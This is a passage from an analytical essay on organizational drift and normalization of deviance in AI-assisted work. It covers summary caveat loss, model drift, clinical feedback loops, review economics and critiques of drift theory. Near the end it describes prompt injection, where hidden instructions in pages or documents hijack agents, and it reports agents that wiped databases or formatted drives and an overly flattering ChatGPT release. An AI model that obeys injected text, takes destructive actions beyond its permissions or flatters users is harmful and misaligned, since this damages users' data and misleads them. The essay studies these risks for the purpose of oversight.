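The insurer might set up a second line of reporting, such as through its risk department. If the two lines are independent, both lose the caveat with probability (1 − 0.41)², or 0.35, so the directors have a 65% chance of hearing about it. But if both departments use the same AI model, and it tends to drop the same kind of caveat each time, both lines will mostly lose the caveat in the same cases. The probability that both lose it is then nearer 0.59, the figure for a single line. Even if the departments use different models, neither line can recover what is missing from a log that both start with.

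| Reporting arrangement | Chance that the caveat reaches the directors |
|---|---|
| One line with four layers | 41% |
| Two independent lines | 65% |
| Two lines that share only the log | 61% |
| Two lines that share every blind spot | 41% |
| One line with two layers | 64% |

The risk department would then be in much the same position as NASA's safety staff, even if the organization chart showed it as independent. Removing two layers from a single reporting line helps about as much as adding a fully independent second one, and it probably costs less.

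In reality, some caveats are much more likely to survive than others. Suppose that half are so obvious that every layer keeps them, and that each layer keeps each of the others with probability 0.6. The first layer still keeps 80% of all caveats. About 56% now reach the directors, but only 13% of the less obvious ones do. An auditor who counted every caveat equally would overestimate how well the chain passes on the less obvious ones.

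### What researchers have measured

The probability of 0.8 is invented, but researchers have measured how often AI summaries drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific abstracts or articles they came from. The summaries were written by ten large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A summary's conclusion counted as too broad if it dropped a reference to the people studied, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation, when the original had done none of these. In one trial, for example, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option"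 for them.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 kept their conclusions within such limits. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of those 80 conclusions, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. In terms of the claims-office example, these models kept the limits with probabilities of roughly 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.

Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies generally made the problem worse. It nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. For DeepSeek, the number of summaries with one rose from 46 in 100 to 87, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24. A manager who asks for more accuracy after a bad summary therefore needs to check whether the request helped.

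The test was strict enough to count changing "was associated" to "is associated" as an error, though that change would probably mislead few readers. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to the many newer models released since.

Peters and Chin-Yee also had three of the models summarize 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for a medical news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the AI summaries. But this doesn't show that an AI digest would be worse than the human one it replaced, because those experts were writing for other doctors, and a busy analyst writing for directors might be less careful.

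Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than overbroad claims, because there is nothing on the page to question. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents an automated method for finding what AI-written clinical summaries leave out. Two doctors independently judged the method's ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries. For 24 summaries, both doctors confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. However, they often disagreed about individual candidates. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71.

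The same doctors also judged possible omissions identified by a process that used a language model, GPT-5-mini. Both doctors confirmed at least one of these omissions in only 12 of the 25 cases. This is a problem for organizations that plan to use one AI system to check another's summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) likewise reports that AI judges are better at verifying what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it lacks.

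That study also gives some evidence from working organizations, because it examined real notes from commercial products for primary and outpatient care in Britain and the United States. Between 27.8% and 96.5% of the notes contained something reportable, depending on the standard used. A single error rate for AI summaries therefore means little without a description of what counted as an error.

Other results are more favourable. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that checks its summaries against patients' records. Two clinicians compared 104 of these summaries with the records and found 97 accurate. This result may look better than the one in *OmitEHR* partly because the doctors in *OmitEHR* had a list of possible omissions to consider, which makes gaps easier to spot. Most of the seven inaccurate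 summaries involved rare illnesses or the order of events over long periods. Warnings in an organization also tend to concern rare events or slow trends, so the 93% average accuracy may overstate how well such a system would pass them on.

All these figures describe a single step from source to summary. They make losses like those in the claims office plausible, but the idea that such losses accumulate over several layers of AI reporting rests on the arithmetic and the analogy with NASA.

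### How AI could bring warnings to the surface

AI could also reduce structural secrecy, because it can read far more than any manager. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 potential faults that could each destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle programme had plenty of data but no convenient way to combine it. An AI system could reread every waiver before each launch and list those that recent flights had given reason to doubt.

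AI could also help managers find warnings that haven't been passed up the hierarchy. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers at two NASA centres exchanged e-mails about the damage the foam might have done, but their messages never reached the mission management team. A manager who could search such messages for signs of concern might have found them within minutes.

Vaughan's own research suggests how useful a good search tool could be. When the 250-page main volume of the Rogers Commission's report came out in June 1986, she treated it as primary data, although it was a summary. She didn't discover until the thirteenth month of her project that the actions she was studying as rule violations had followed NASA's rules. She also came across the document explaining the phrase "acceptable risk" by chance. A good search tool might have found it much sooner.

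*OmitEHR* also supports this case, since an automated method found omissions that both doctors considered meaningful. But both doctors rejected 109 of the method's 250 candidates. Searching an entire company's records could produce far more false alarms, and if managers had to read hundreds of warnings a week, those warnings would soon become routine signals in Vaughan's sense.

Better searching would also be of limited help where people have the information but misinterpret it. NASA's booster engineers already knew about the O-ring damage because they had measured it themselves. A search for the word "catastrophe" in NASA's files would have found Boisjoly's memo, but possibly also entries for hundreds of other parts in the same official category as the O-rings.

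A search also can't find foam strikes that nobody recorded, or files that its user isn't allowed to open, such as those behind the information barriers inside some AI companies. Searching could even make the records worse. Some of the engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia told investigators they had feared ridicule if they spoke up, and they might have written less in their e-mails if they had known that managers could search them.

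The benefit also depends on which documents the system searches. It can find the estimate of 31 wrong refusals if it can read the reviewers' comments in the claims office. With access only to past digests and board papers, it will find the figure of about five errors a week repeated month after month, and that consistency may make the figure look more reliable.

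## How a changing model and weakening review conceal each other

The five wrong refusals in the reviewers' log could mislead the directors even if every summary reported the figure correctly. The number of errors reviewers find depends on how many the AI system makes and how thoroughly people check. Both can change at once, and the changes can cancel out in that number.

### Three sources of model drift

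Model drift is a change in an AI system's accuracy or behaviour over time. It can come from a change in the inputs, the correct answers or the model itself, and monitoring that detects one of these changes can miss the others.

Data drift, a change in the inputs, is the easiest kind of change to detect. It happened in the claims office when the insurer started selling a new kind of policy. Software can compare this month's claims with those in the training data and show that the amounts or types of damage have shifted. The comparison doesn't use the correct decision for any claim, so it can't show whether the system is deciding the unfamiliar claims badly.

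The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls concept drift. Suppose a court rules that insurers must pay for a type of water damage they used to refuse. The claims look the same as before and the system gives the same answers, but some of those answers are now wrong. To detect this, someone who knows the new rule has to decide a sample of recent claims independently, which gives the office correct answers (called labels in machine learning) to compare with the system's decisions. The outdated refusals would still count as correct if the office used last year's labels, and they might if it used labels from a reviewer who had simply approved what the system proposed.

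Even with good labels, the choice of score matters. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it, unchanged, on records from 2018 to 2023. The usual accuracy score for such models is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher risk score than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day grew from 0.04 to 7.42. A model can rank patients well even when its risk estimates are wrong for all of them, and a manager who plans beds needs accurate estimates. The 0.04 is artificially low because it comes from the training data, but this can't fully explain the increase in error, since most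 of it came between 2020 and 2022.

Finally, the supplier can change the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the supplier keeps the model but alters its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the supplier replaces or withdraws the model offered under a given name. Suppliers alone decide on these changes, and customers may learn of them only from documentation, if at all.

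A customer can look for such changes by regularly running a fixed set of test requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome, such as an approval or a referral to a person, differs between versions. This misses changes within an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Some disagreement is also normal without a version change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found disagreement between runs of the same version 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. A fixed test set also can't reveal problems with a policy introduced after the office compiled the set.

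Many organizations have none of these checks and monitor only for crashes and slow responses. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that such monitoring doesn't detect a decline in the quality of the answers.

### Why the number of errors found can stay flat

If reviewers choose outputs at random, the number of errors they find is easy to calculate:

errors found per 1,000 outputs = 1,000 × true error rate × review rate × catch rate

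Suppose the claims office reviews 60% of decisions. The table compares its starting position with two ways review could weaken while the true error rate doubles.

| | At the start | Fewer reviews | Less thorough reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Review rate | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Errors found per 1,000 outputs | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Errors found per 1,000 reviewed outputs | 16 | 32 | 16 |
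| Undetected errors per 1,000 outputs | 10.4 | 30.4 | 30.4 |

A dashboard of errors found would show the same number in both cases, even though undetected errors almost tripled. The weaker review and the model's decline hide each other. If the true error rate had stayed at 2%, halving the review rate would have cut the errors found to 4.8 per 1,000, and someone might have asked why.

The two changes can conceal each other without matching exactly. In a batch of 1,000 decisions, chance alone can easily move the number of errors found by three in either direction. If the error rate doubled but the review rate fell only to 40%, reviewers would find 12.8 errors instead of 9.6, a difference a manager could attribute to chance, even though undetected errors would rise to 27.2.

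Dividing the number of errors caught by the number of decisions reviewed reveals the doubled error rate when the office reviews fewer decisions, but not when reviewers become less thorough. To detect the change in the second case, the office also needs to know the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. It can measure this by inserting known errors into the decisions under review.

A flat count can also make matters worse if the manager takes it as proof that the system is stable and reduces review again. But a flat count doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The formula shows how quality could have declined at the software company that doubled its output while the share of reverted changes held steady, but it doesn't establish that quality did decline.

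### When staff decisions become training data

The undetected errors can also affect the next version of the model. Suppose the claims office retrains its system every year on final decisions. With the lower review rate in the table, 30.4 of every 40 faulty decisions (76%) go uncorrected and enter the training data as correct answers. If the office uses the same records to test the new version, any of these errors that it repeats will count as correct. The old system's error rate will also appear in the records as just under 1%, when it was 4%.

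*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied this process in experiments with image classifiers, language models, and models that label the roles of people and objects in pictures. Retraining on data that included earlier outputs could make a model more useful overall while amplifying its biases. The amount of amplification varied, and models whose outputs varied in roughly the same proportions as the original data tended to be more stable. These results show that the loop can occur, but not how quickly it would develop in an office where reviewers correct some of the errors.

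### When a prediction changes the outcome

In medicine, labels often come from what later happens to the patient rather than from a reviewer's approval. These labels can also mislead, because doctors act on the model's predictions and change the outcomes. For example, a model might flag 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of those cases, the records will show that only ten flagged patients got worse, so the share of correct alerts will seem to be 10% instead of 30%.

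Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%, although the model's real accuracy hadn't changed. A hospital that trusted such figures might abandon a model that was saving lives. It could get reliable labels by hiding the predictions for randomly chosen patients, but those patients might then receive worse care. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating statistically how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented, which requires knowing well how effective the treatment is.

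The error can also go the other way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would help most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUROC stays the same or even improves. The argument is mathematical, with numerical experiments, and does not require unusual treatment effects.

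Retraining can add to the problem. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which researchers retrained a death-prediction model once after it had begun to influence care. The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, its ability to avoid flagging patients who would not have died. When two models were used together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

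Developers of real systems have recognized the same difficulty. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors could already see and act on the third version of the score while the fourth was in development. If they prevented an admission, that patient could look low-risk in the data for the fourth version. This identifies a risk but does not measure how much the score had changed.

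### Ten thousand alerts and an uncertain label

The sepsis models of Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, show how hard these effects are to measure. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic released its first model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model may have performed poorly in some evaluations because it used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect what a doctor already suspected.

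In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, but more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It still produced many false alarms; with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

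The researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they showed signs of organ failure and clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. These clinicians had seen the model's alerts. An alert could therefore prompt both orders and turn a borderline patient into a recorded case, which would make the alert look correct. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated would not be counted.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed significantly since the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The steady rate is less reassuring than it seems, because the total could also stay flat if clinicians ordered more tests for flagged patients and fewer for everyone else. The comparison between versions may also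 favour the new one, because clinicians saw its alerts during the comparison but not the old model's. If the hospitals adjusted the new version on records from years when the old alerts were active, those alerts may also have influenced its training labels.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the new version's scores from clinicians at a Massachusetts hospital group. Over 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.89 under the same general definition of sepsis. That is within the range from the other four health systems, which suggests that alerts don't account for most of the measured accuracy, although the hospitals differ. The researchers found no drift during the five-and-a-half-month study. But the hidden scores couldn't influence treatment, so this result provides little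 evidence about feedback after deployment.

The score also depended on how sepsis was defined. The same patients included 5,832 sepsis cases under one definition and 2,366 under another, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions Dutta and colleagues tested. A hospital that changed its definition might therefore see apparent drift in a model that was working as before. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, an early sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

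False alarms also give managers a reason to raise the model's alert threshold. In Wong and colleagues' study, hospitals would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Raising the threshold would usually reduce the number of alerts and increase the share that were correct, so a manager who tracked those two figures would see an improvement. But the model would also miss more patients with sepsis. If staff had come to rely on the model, some of those patients might never receive the orders that would identify them as sepsis cases, and the records would not show that the model had missed them.

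This loop is inferred, because the researchers didn't follow hospitals as the hospitals changed their thresholds. They found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. They also calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

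Few hospitals are likely to notice such problems unless they plan to look for them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study that found that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after deployment.

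### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Supplier updates are the source of drift with the most direct evidence from systems in use. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 language-model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each service assigned to the first piece of text in its reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something.

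The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers and none at the other three, which included OpenAI. That is a little under one per service per year. Most of the changes affected models with public weights, where customers might expect more stability. The researchers had no independent record to confirm the changes, and they couldn't tell from the test whether a change made the answers better or worse. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

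*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that the coding agent Claude Code had become worse. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints for Fortune on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three separate changes.

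On 4 March the company reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, and it told users about the change. On 26 March it tried to cut costs by clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so the agent seemed forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding.

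The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews. The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic had introduced that instruction together with a new model. *AI Assurance* treats simultaneous changes to a model and its instructions as the riskiest kind of update, because it is hard to tell which change caused a problem.

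Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. An organization can therefore have drift in one product but not in another that uses the same model. Testing before release also failed to prevent a harmful update in 2025, when OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT (discussed in the section on AI developers).

Updates can also break the workarounds people have developed for a system's faults. In the claims office, reviewers might retype the amounts from handwritten receipts because the system misreads them. If an update enabled the system to read handwriting, it might count both the receipt and the typed amount, and pay twice.

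Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar effect in the supplier's software. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next piece of text, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second fault. That fault then began to affect users' answers. The company's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

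Anthropic says that users' reports helped it find the faults in both cases. But users can report only the errors they notice. If a customer's reviewers read fewer outputs or read them less carefully, the supplier will receive fewer reports and may take longer to discover that its update caused the problem.

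## Telling harmful drift from justified adaptation

An organization that reviews fewer AI outputs than it did last year may be drifting, or it may have learned that it was checking more than it needed to. Gradual change under pressure doesn't show which is true, because safe organizations change in the same way. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 4* (2022) describes aviation as always under pressure and adapting to it. Some critics of Dekker even doubt that drift is more than a name people give to an organization's history once they know it ended badly.

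### Whether drift is only hindsight

Critics start with how researchers choose their cases. Challenger, Columbia and flight 261 became case studies because they ended in disaster, and anyone who searches such a history for warnings will probably find some. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on patient safety, calls this "a seemingly universal truth" about major accidents. Grotan (2011) points out in *The stratified and dialectical anatomy of organizational resilience* that without an accident, the clues are fuzzier and may be missing altogether.

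Researchers also rarely count the organizations that changed in the same way and had no accident. Suppose 900 of 1,000 airlines gradually lengthen a maintenance interval. If 1% of each group has an accident, nine of the airlines that lengthened the interval will have one, and so will one of the others. A researcher who studies those ten accidents will find drift before nine of them, even though the longer interval didn't affect the risk. The researcher could discover this only by comparing those ten airlines with the 990 that had no accident, which accident investigators have no reason to visit.

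*A very temporary operating instruction* describes a procedural change in air traffic control that unexpectedly disrupted normal operations and created new safety problems. Adaptations that nobody was monitoring helped keep the wider system safe. If there had been a collision, investigators might have called the same adaptations drift.

Finally, an analyst who knows how a history ended can choose where it begins. Robert Long, a persistent critic of mainstream safety theory, raises this point about a study of the 2010 disaster at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand. He says the researchers assumed that drift was real, went back three years and made the event fit (*Fallibility Realised is NOT 'Drift into Failure'*, 2025). The history of flight 261 is open to the same complaint, because the growth in the greasing interval depends heavily on which early figure the analyst starts from.

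If all this is right, explaining an accident by "drift" may add nothing to the fact that it happened. Long complains that people count uneventful periods as success until something goes wrong, and then decide that the organization had been drifting. The theory can also seem impossible to disprove. *Conversation Aviation* (2026), published by the European aviation regulator EASA, warns that a lack of major accidents can create complacency, which grows as small deviations "work out fine". That may well be correct, but if accidents confirm drift and their absence is a reason to suspect it, no safety record could count against the theory.

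### How much of the theory survives

Case studies of disasters can't show how often drift leads to accidents, so the objection is strongest against claims about that frequency. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies and accept this limit. They also acknowledge that the full record of normalization exists only after the failure the theory predicts.

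The hindsight objection is weaker against an account of what happened inside one organization. Vaughan relied on documents that NASA wrote before the Challenger accident, and they show the standard for acceptable O-ring damage shifting. Hindsight may have led her to study the O-ring joint instead of another part, but it didn't create the change in what engineers accepted.

Long prefers to explain failures by fallibility, since people and the systems they build always make mistakes. But fallibility doesn't explain why changes tend to go in one direction. Fallible managers should sometimes have a part greased too often, yet four of Alaska Airlines' five changes to its greasing interval made it longer. Five changes are too few to prove much, but the steady pressures Rasmussen describes would at least explain the pattern.

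Another critique, *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), calls drift a "mystifying construct" and argues that explanations based on it assume a predefined, optimal way of making decisions. This is a fair criticism of studies that treat every departure from a written procedure as deviance. It applies less well to Dekker, who holds that the decisions made sense to the people who made them.

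*A review of Drift Into Failure* quotes Dekker's suggestion that organizations rotate staff between similar operations, because people with different experience can make small steps visible and open to discussion. This is part of his answer to the charge of hindsight, since people could then notice drift before an accident. But a newcomer may see that a practice has changed without being able to tell whether it has become dangerous.

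Studying ordinary work could supply the missing cases. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, want safety researchers to focus on work instead of accidents. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, describe two fields that already do. One studies high-reliability organizations, which have very few accidents despite complex, tightly coupled technology. The other, resilience engineering, explains success and failure by the same variability in how people work. If that explanation is right, seeing staff depart from a procedure is little help in predicting whether the work will succeed or fail. *Why digital health fails silently* describes how the same workarounds by clinicians keep care going and hide weaknesses in the software.

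### An airline that works with smaller margins

A regional airline in Norway shows why distance from a standard is a poor measure of drift. It flies to short runways on the coast, where people accepted smaller safety margins in return for reliable service to isolated communities. Other parts of the industry wouldn't accept the conditions its pilots fly in or the discretion they use. Yet *Standardization of Safety and the Risk of Reliability Drift* (Pettersen, Schulman and Engen, 2016) reports that short-runway operations have a reliability record comparable to the rest of aviation.

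They attribute this to a different strategy, which has its own technical requirements and its own demands on crew training and experience. They define reliability drift as adaptations that put an organization's continued reliability at risk. By this definition, the airline's smaller margins need not be drift as long as it maintains the measures that compensate for them. A common European standard could cause drift if it displaced those measures, even though the airline would then look more normal to an auditor.

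This is one case, and a comparable record for a small part of the industry would prove less because it would contain fewer flights. But the idea of managing drift has also influenced people who inspect organizations, including Soule, who has led such inspections. In *HRO 15c*, he cites a 2019 paper by Pettersen and Schulman for the view that detecting and managing drift makes an organization more resilient. He also draws on the paper to warn that a local change to a procedure can undermine resilience elsewhere. Soule wrote in an earlier post that drift from a baseline doesn't mean the baseline was correct.

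Whether a change in practice is harmful drift or justified adaptation depends on whether the organization has kept its risk under control. When the change affects the review of AI outputs, the organization can estimate much of that risk before an accident happens. If only an accident could reveal the risk, this test would be circular.

### When reviewing an AI output pays

O-rings didn't improve between flights, but AI models often improve between versions. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, an organization that still checks every output may be wasting effort that would prevent more harm elsewhere. Reviewing an output is worth the cost if

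error rate × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of review

The loss avoided is the harm one uncorrected error would do, including harm to customers and others outside the organization. Suppose this harm is 10,000 times the cost of a review, and reviewers catch half the errors. Review is then worthwhile if the error rate is above 1 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.02%. At exactly that rate, reviewers would detect one error in every 10,000 outputs. By the 3/n bound, ruling out a higher detection rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 reviewed outputs with no detected errors.

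The figure of 30,000 would be the same with any other catch rate, because the condition depends on the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, and a clean record puts an upper limit on that product. An organization can therefore judge whether its current review is worthwhile without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

An organization can't conclude that an AI system's outputs are safe just because reviewing them costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose the system gets 0.1% of outputs wrong, reviewers catch only 5% of those errors, and each review costs twice as much as the loss it prevents on average. By that comparison, the organization should stop reviewing. But errors would still cost it or its customers an average of ten times the price of a review for every output. The organization needs better review, because stopping the current reviews wouldn't reduce those losses.

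A new safeguard can also make human review less worthwhile. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers blocked 13.6% of them and the automated check blocked 89%. If people and software miss commands independently, a person reviewing what the automated check lets through would stop only another 1.5% of all dangerous commands. Dangerous commands would then have to be about nine times as common to justify human approval as they would without the automated check. The calculation would change if people were especially good at noticing what the software misses, but the company's article doesn't report whether they are.

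A clean record of 30,000 outputs applies only to one model doing one kind of task. An office that reviews 200 outputs a day needs 150 working days to collect that many. If its supplier replaces the model every 100 working days, the office never reaches 30,000. The count also starts from zero for a new kind of task, even if the model stays the same. If a new type of policy brings in 50 claims a day, the office would need 600 working days to reach 30,000, even if it reviewed every claim.

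Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that each more capable generation of AI needs its own evidence of safety, separate from the record of earlier models. Starting from zero with each new version will sometimes be too cautious. If the new version gives the right answers on several thousand old cases, the office has some reason to trust it sooner. But an organization that has stopped reviewing altogether won't collect the evidence that should make it resume reviewing.

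### Tests that don't need an accident

The cases so far suggest four things to check when an organization relaxes a safeguard. The first is whether anyone decided to relax it. Alaska's greasing interval grew partly as a side effect of changes to its A checks, and human review at the software company fell behind as output doubled. A change that nobody chose is unlikely to have had a safety analysis. But a decision alone doesn't justify a change. NASA formally approved every flight with damaged O-rings.

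Someone should also have cited new safety evidence that could have shown the change was a bad idea. Alaska's "demonstrated reliability" does not meet this standard, and neither does a lack of complaints about an AI system. A sample of cases that experts decide without seeing the AI's answer would meet it. The evidence should date from before the change, because a manager can always write a justification afterward.

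A justified change should be reversible when the evidence gets worse. NASA did badly by this standard because it kept flying the shuttle after nozzle-joint damage in April 1985 far exceeded the calculated limit. An organization can apply this test before bad news arrives by checking whether managers wrote down in advance what result would make them restore the old safeguard, and whether they still have the staff to do it.

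Timing can also help, and Barkett and colleagues propose using it to assess the safety policies that AI companies publish and revise. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, but competitive events if it is normalizing deviance. Barkett and colleagues say that timing only partly distinguishes the two, and applying it to a single organization's review rate goes beyond their proposal.

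The two kinds of event can also coincide. A rival's new product may push a company to adopt a better model, so the company is under competitive pressure but also has a real reason to review less. One change can't show a pattern, and even four could line up by chance. If each change were equally likely to follow a safety finding or a competitive event, all four would follow competitive events about 6% of the time.

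### Two insurers that make the same cut

Suppose two insurers, Northern and Coastal, each use AI to decide 1,000 claims a day, of which 850 are small and 150 are large. Both start by reviewing every decision, at $3 each, then cut their review rate to 20%. A wrong decision causes an average of $150 of harm on a small claim and $6,000 on a large one. Reviewers correct 0.3% of the decisions they review, whether the claim is small or large, so each review prevents an average of $0.45 of harm on a small claim and $18 on a large one.

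Northern calculates these figures before it changes anything. It also tests its reviewers with deliberate errors and finds that they catch 80% of them. Even perfect reviewers would prevent only about $0.56 of harm per small claim, less than the $3 each check costs. Northern keeps reviewing all 150 large claims, along with 50 small ones chosen at random to detect whether the system gets worse. Coastal reviews 200 claims a day at random, which leaves 120 large claims unchecked.

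Both insurers save $2,400 a day on reviews. The errors they no longer correct cause about $360 of harm a day at Northern and nearly $2,500 at Coastal, so Coastal's cut in reviews costs slightly more than it saves. Its accounts may not show this, because much of the harm falls on customers whose claims it wrongly refused. A regulator who compared only the two review rates would see no difference between the companies.

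| Test | Northern | Coastal |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone decide on the change? | Managers approve a plan for which claims to stop reviewing | Managers cut the number of reviewers, and the review rate falls as a result |
| Did they cite new safety evidence? | Correction rates for each size of claim, and the seeded errors | Few complaints over the past year |
| Does the change reverse when evidence worsens? | When the supplier replaces the model, full review returns until there is new evidence | After the same update, corrections double from about 12 to 24 a month, and the review rate stays at 20% |
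| What came just before it? | The results of the seeded-error test | A rival's promise to pay claims within two days |

Coastal fails all four tests, but real organizations will often have mixed results. If Northern had made the same plan in the week of the rival's promise, the timing would look suspicious, but its evidence and its return to full review would still count strongly in its favour. If Northern had kept the lower review rate after the model changed, an adaptation justified in March could have become drift by July.

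Northern could still have a serious failure, and Coastal might never have one. The tests classify each company before anyone knows the outcome, so researchers could follow both kinds of organization and compare how often they fail. If the accident rate were 1% a year for one kind and 2% for the other, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 organizations of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

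## Whether AI developers are normalizing deviance

Northern and Coastal were easy to tell apart because the example included their internal figures. Outsiders know much less about the companies that develop AI models, and must rely on published policies, incident reports and the testimony of people who left. Two essays argue that this evidence already fits Vaughan's theory.

### Rehberger on "it worked last time"

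Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that AI companies are normalizing deviance. Language models sometimes ignore instructions or make things up, so he thinks software should check their output before acting on it, as it would check anything from an untrusted source. Instead, he argues, companies are building agents that act on the output directly. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the companies then relax their controls or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

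His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Researchers keep demonstrating such attacks, so he concludes that developers either don't know about the weakness or have accepted it. He also mentions agents that mistakenly formatted hard drives or wiped a company's database. Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious economic harm.

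A clean record is weaker evidence of safety from attackers than of safety from ordinary faults. The 3/n bound holds only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones, and attackers may wait until agents control enough money or data to be worth attacking. Many products also depend on the same few models, so one technique could work against all of them. Rehberger is therefore right that the absence of a successful attack is little evidence of security.

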